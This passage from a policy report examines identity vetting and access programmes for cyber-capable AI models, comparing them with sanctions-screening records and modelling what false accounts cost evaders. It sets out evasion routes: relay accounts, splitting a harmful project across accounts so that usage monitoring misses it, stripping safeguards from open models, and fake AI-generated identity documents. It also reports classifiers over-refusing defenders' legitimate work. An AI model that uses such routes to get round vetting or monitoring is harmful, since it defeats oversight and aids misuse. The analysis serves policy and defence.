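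OpenAI checks members' identities, requires legal attestations about their work and monitors their use. From September 1 it required individual members to have hardware security keys, which are small devices needed to log in. A thief who steals a password can't use it without the device. A member could still lend out the key, but sharing one among hundreds of strangers is much harder than sharing a password.

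Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began in April and was free to join. Participants had to let Anthropic retain their data, which lets it investigate suspicious use afterwards. By October the programme had three tiers and included Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic, organisations using the API or on an Enterprise contract could apply for any tier, while customers on cheaper plans could apply for one called Defense Access. Everybody else could ask Claude to review code or look for flaws in their own programs, but its classifiers might interrupt them if they tried to analyse malware or test an exploit.

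The vetting can be quick. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) hit one of Claude's blocks in the morning, applied to the programme and was approved that afternoon. That speed was convenient for an honest researcher, but it leaves little time to check an applicant's background.

The limited releases and verified programmes differ greatly in size:

| Release or programme | Date in 2026 | Who decided on admission | Reported size |
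|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | April to June 12 | Anthropic | About 200 firms |
| Mythos 5, after the second letter | June 26 | Commerce Department | About 100 companies and agencies |
| GPT-5.6 preview | June 26 to early July | OpenAI, at the government's request | 20 partners |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | From April | OpenAI | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams |

The last figure is the size OpenAI said it was scaling up to, not the number of people it had admitted. OpenAI could investigate 20 partners individually, but with thousands of members it has to rely more on automated identity checks and monitoring what members do. It has also created smaller groups within the programme. It released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5 to selected Red customers first and promised to include the rest later. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders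 and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model developed working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a single wrongly admitted member could do considerably more damage than before.

### Misuse and the people left out

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* warns applicants that its vetting measures won't prevent all potential misuse and describes them as an addition to its other safeguards. In August the company also planned to strengthen the barriers that stop unauthorised users from joining, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*. Approved accounts are tempting to steal or buy because they can be used for work that is blocked on ordinary accounts. An employee of an approved organisation could also misuse an account without lying about who they are. OpenAI is especially cautious about customers who reach its models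 through another company's platform, where it may see less of what they do.

Security workers outside these programmes complain that models refuse too much of their legitimate work, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. The refusals are partly deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Some defenders who qualify for access may still be unable to afford the tools. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services.

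Vetting involves the same trade-off as name matching. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme and 50 of them are criminals. If the check stops 80% of the criminals and wrongly rejects 5% of the others, the provider admits 10 criminals and turns away about 500 honest applicants. A stricter check with rates of 96% and 20% would admit only two criminals but turn away nearly 2,000 honest applicants. The provider might reasonably choose the first check for a model that analyses malware and the second for one that writes exploits. Either way, it would have to find the criminals it admitted by monitoring how they use their accounts.

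## How far the record of software sales applies to AI models

Apple, SAP, Microsoft and Exodus all served customers they were supposed to refuse. This doesn't mean Anthropic and OpenAI are unable to keep such customers out, because settlements record only some of what screening does, and using a model on its provider's servers is different from installing a program.

### What the settlements leave out

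Suppose 1,000 excluded customers apply to each of two companies. The first refuses 990, then finds and discloses five of the ten it missed. The second refuses only 500 and also finds and discloses five. Each settlement would describe five violations, although the second company let in 50 times as many excluded customers. Neither settlement would count the refusals, and nobody would know about the 495 excluded customers still using the second company's product.

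Agencies also publish only some of the failures they know about. In 2024–25 OFSI recorded 394 suspected breaches of British financial sanctions, 214 of them self-reported. That year it closed 23 cases with a warning letter after finding a breach, and two with a fine. It doesn't publish warning letters. The fines went to a concierge company and the Moscow office of a law firm, so readers could learn nothing about software from them.

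The proportions are similar in the United States. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* reports 53 completed administrative enforcement actions and 455 warning letters for the year. The law firm Troutman notes that, by BIS's account, nearly all voluntary disclosures have ended in a warning letter or no action. The engineering company Exyte was an exception and was penalized $1.5 million despite its disclosure.

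Reporting duties affect which industries appear in the record. Britain's Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation (OTSI, 2026) received 178 reports and referrals in the year to March 2026. Of these, 111 came from industries that must report suspected breaches, mainly finance and law. Software companies can usually choose whether to report. OTSI opened only about 6% of its cases on its own initiative and had not yet fined anyone.

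The number of cases also depends on the agency's strategy. OFAC took 153 enforcement actions against companies in 2003, with an average penalty of $22,858. In 2018 it took seven, with an average penalty of $8.2 million. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, describes this as a shift from pursuing many small cases to pursuing a few large ones. The drop in cases is therefore not enough to show that compliance improved.

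A settlement is still good evidence of how a particular control can fail. Apple's case shows that a few full stops and capital letters can make a name search miss a listed developer, which would be true even if Apple had correctly refused a thousand others. But the case doesn't show how often such searches fail.

The evidence about AI models has a different bias because most of it comes from the providers, which choose what to publish, and from researchers who study relays. Anthropic can describe only the distillation campaigns it has detected, and it usually has no legal duty to disclose a breach of its own terms. Comparing the number of OFAC settlements with the number of accounts Anthropic has banned would therefore be almost useless for judging whose screening works better.

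### Testing the checks directly

Researchers have got around this problem in banking by posing as customers. For *Global Shell Games*, a team sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries, asking for anonymous shell companies. The team posed as a range of low- and high-risk customers, including would-be money launderers and terrorist financiers. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed their own shell companies and used them to seek accounts at all the world's internationally connected banks. Because the researchers decided how risky each applicant looked, they could compare the banks' answers, including refusals that would never appear in an enforcement notice.

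Banks tended to accept or reject applicants outright rather than ask high-risk ones more questions, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). The applicants' stated annual revenue, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million, made surprisingly little difference.

Researchers could run a similar test on AI providers by recruiting volunteers in permitted and excluded places. They would record how many people in each group could register, how long their accounts lasted and how much they used the model before being suspended. They would probably need the provider's consent, since the excluded volunteers would otherwise be breaching its terms. Outsiders can measure some things without consent. Fang and colleagues, for example, checked whether 28 relay offers delivered the advertised model, but that test couldn't show how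 many false accounts a provider had caught.

Random audits would also help. Suppose a provider investigates 2,000 of its 10 million accounts, chosen at random, and finds that six belong to excluded customers. The best estimate would be 0.3%, or 30,000 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11,000 to 65,000. The true number could be higher, because some customers' false papers would fool the auditors too. Avellar and Grunewald recommend random samples for tracing exported chips, along with independent audits of sellers' KYC checks. BIS already inspects exports after delivery and completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, but its summary omits how many customers failed them.

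### A rented model and an installed program

A model provider has more control over a customer than SAP had over an Iranian front company. If SAP cut off the company's downloads, it could presumably keep running the version it had already installed, but a suspended Claude customer loses access to the model immediately. The provider can therefore correct a mistake it made at registration if it keeps checking its customers, which Microsoft was sometimes slow to do.

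Usage logs give the provider more evidence than the internet addresses that SAP and ShapeShift ignored. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, searches for patterns across many conversations. It found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to produce search-engine spam, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Qian warns that Clio would have much more trouble detecting a harmful project if someone divided it into innocent-looking requests and spread them across several relay accounts.

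Only a few companies sell the most capable models, so a government can change the rules for much of the market by dealing with those firms. Enforcing the rules on every user is harder. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that identity checks for AI training usually involve large customers who book long computing jobs, whereas an API receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other software.

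Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models. The technology for 15 of them was already in commercial use, but he found that they were ready only if the company serving the model cooperated and the user had low to medium capabilities. He judged none adequate against a state that ran the service itself. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of them and gave the same rating to five. Relay operators are a serious problem for such controls because they stand between the provider and the user and have strong reasons not to cooperate.

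Late detection harms an AI company more than it harmed Netflix, because a distiller can train a new model on the answers it has already collected, while a copied film can't be used to make new films on request. Even an ordinary customer keeps the programs Claude has written, which still work after the customer is banned.

SAP's cloud customers shared their access with particular users in Iran. A relay, by contrast, is a business that wants as many users as possible, so it has a reason to replace suspended accounts and keep advertising.

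Excluded customers also have better substitutes for AI models than they had for much of the older software. A company that runs its accounts and warehouses on SAP can't easily replace it, but a programmer who loses Claude can send the same request to another model within minutes. That model may be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, so no provider can suspend its users. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (June 2026), RUSI, a British defence think tank, judged that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed sharply. Some open models were approaching the best closed ones on cybersecurity tests, although closed models still led in the most difficult reasoning about how to exploit flaws.

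### What a false account costs

Suppose that a false account costs $50, including the phone number, the bank card and any identity check, and that the evader then pays the normal price for using the model. The added cost is:

added cost = price of the account ÷ value of use before the ban

If the provider bans the account after $1,000 of use, the evader has paid an extra 5%. If it bans the account after $100, the extra is 50%. An account that costs $500 and lasts for $1,000 of use also adds 50%. All the figures in this table are invented:

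| Price of a false account | Use before the ban | Added cost | Extra cost for $1 million of use | Extra cost for $10 of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $50 |
| $50 | $100 | 50% | $500,000 | $50 |
| $500 | $1,000 | 50% | $500,000 | $500 |
| $500 | $100 | 500% | $5 million | $500 |

For someone who needs a lot of use, being banned ten times sooner is as expensive as paying ten times more for each false account. But faster bans affect only the legitimate customers whom the provider wrongly suspects, while making false accounts more expensive usually requires stricter registration checks for everyone. If a new identity check stops nine false applications in ten and each attempt costs $50, a working account costs an average of $500, but every legitimate customer who has to take the check must also produce a passport.

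The same arithmetic applies to the distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February. The companies got about 670 exchanges from each of 24,000 accounts. At $50 an account, the accounts would have cost $1.2 million, or about 7.5 cents per exchange. If Anthropic had banned every account after 70 exchanges, the same 16 million exchanges would have taken about 229,000 accounts and $11.4 million. A large technology company could perhaps afford that, but it would have to find that many accounts, and the sellers would probably raise their prices.

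How much an evader will pay depends on the alternatives. Suppose $1,000 of Claude use is worth $300 more to a company than the same work by an open-weight model, after subtracting what each costs. The company will give up on false accounts once they add more than 30% to the cost of using Claude, so the 50% in the middle rows of the table would drive it away. Good substitutes therefore make an exclusion easier to enforce, but they also reduce what it achieves, because the company carries on with a model that is nearly as good. Many relay customers already pay much less than the official price, and for them an extra 50% might only shrink the discount.

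Someone who needs an answer to only one dangerous question, and $10 of use to get it, buys one $50 account and never needs another. Banning the account faster doesn't help if the ban still comes after the answer. Raising the price to $500 might deter a teenager but would hardly deter a government. RUSI cites Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets.

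To prevent harm from a single request, the provider has to block the answer or limit the dangerous ability to people it has already vetted. Closing the account afterwards may prevent further requests, and may give investigators a lead if the account points to a real person. But suspending accounts quickly offers little protection here, although it matters a great deal against bulk copying.

### Proposals for identity checks

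*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) was an early proposal for KYC checks in AI. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to make companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI check their customers, because American clouds supplied so much of that power. Later proposals apply the checks to people who use a finished model.

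Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends vetting people who want access to dual-use abilities, which could serve both useful and harmful purposes. Applicants might have to describe their intended use and show government identification. The company could compare their names with lists of known terrorists, search the news for them and review their past requests. After granting access, it would watch for sudden changes in usage or account ownership. It might also have to prohibit VPNs, because it couldn't otherwise trust a connection's apparent location.

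The proposal borrows from DNA synthesis and banking. American guidance on synthetic DNA recommends that sellers check the ordered sequence against known pathogens and verify that the buyer is "a legitimate member of the scientific community". Banks must identify their customers and report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Some customers split their transactions to stay below that limit, and doing so became a crime. Someone who splits a harmful project among several AI accounts may risk only suspension, so without a similar law, identity checks would be weaker for AI than the comparison with banks suggests.

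*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents know-your-customer (KYC) checks as a way to avoid restricting useful work too much, especially scientific research. A provider that knows its customers can give a biologist access to a capability it wouldn't offer to everyone, and withdraw that access if the biologist tries to get around the safeguards.

Developers' own safety plans may not be firm enough to guarantee such checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the plans of 12 companies on 65 criteria for risk management in general. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Many plans used phrases such as "may consider", which leave the company free to do nothing. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own plan, but it is unclear what would count as violating a plan this vague.

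Bills in Congress use some of the same tools for other purposes. The FRONTIER Act, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* described it in July 2026, would create a public register of frontier developers and require them to disclose their beneficial owners. The Commerce Department would then know who owns an AI company, but not who its customers are. The GUARD Act would require chatbot users to prove their age with more than a typed date of birth. IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* reports that the bill defines chatbots broadly enough to cover schoolwork tools, customer support and AI-powered search. Age checks could make people more used to identifying themselves to a chatbot, but proof that someone is over 18 doesn't show where they live or whom they work for. The bill against model theft, described above, comes closer to customer screening.

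### Privacy, exclusion and displacement

Privacy is a bigger concern for model use than for model training. A record that a company rented 10,000 chips reveals little about any individual, while someone's requests to a chatbot may reveal an illness, a failing marriage or an unpublished invention. Ansari argues that the law on monitoring individual requests is less developed than the technology for it. If providers also had to collect every user's passport, they would hold this private information together with the user's verified identity.

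Supporters of KYC can reply that only a few users need to identify themselves. One design in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* asks for permission only when someone tries to use a dual-use ability. A person who wants help with a cover letter never sees the check, and the provider can offer the powerful model to more people. This answers the objection about passports well, but it is less convincing about monitoring, because the provider must inspect everyone's requests to know when to ask for permission. However, providers already run classifiers on requests, so the additional loss of privacy would fall mainly on the people who had to give their names.

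RUSI's main concern is exclusion. It accepts reasonable arguments for giving vetted experts more access, but asks who sets the access levels, whether the criteria are public and what a rejected applicant can do. It notes that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have. Users in allied countries also learned from the June order that a decision in Washington could cut off their access to a frontier model overnight.

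Checking customers individually can exclude fewer people than banning whole countries or all foreigners, but the evidence from banks weakens this defence. If AI companies respond to a KYC duty as the banks in the experiment did, they will reject applicants who look risky without investigating them. People from countries such as Iran and Cuba, whom many websites already refuse even when the law allows service, would be the most likely to be rejected. Publishing criteria, giving reasons for refusals and running a working appeal process would reduce the problem but make each applicant more expensive to vet.

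Displacement is harder to answer because it could defeat the purpose of the checks. People whom American companies refuse may turn to Chinese or open-weight models. RUSI points out that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Ansari adds that rules for commercial providers become much less effective once people run models on their own hardware, where they can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Others may stay with Claude but use a bought or fake identity. Qian says that AI-generated documents and faces have already passed identity checks on major platforms.

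Avellar and Grunewald's argument about chips, that a check can be worthwhile if it makes evasion harder, is a partial reply, but it holds only as long as the substitute is worse in a way that matters. A provider could therefore limit identity checks to abilities that no downloadable model has, and drop each check when an open model catches up. If catching up took nine months, defenders would have that long to repair the flaws that the closed model could find. Anthropic limited access to Mythos to give defenders time to do this. Once an open model had caught up, criminals could download the ability without an identity check, so keeping the check would mostly inconvenience people who complied with it.
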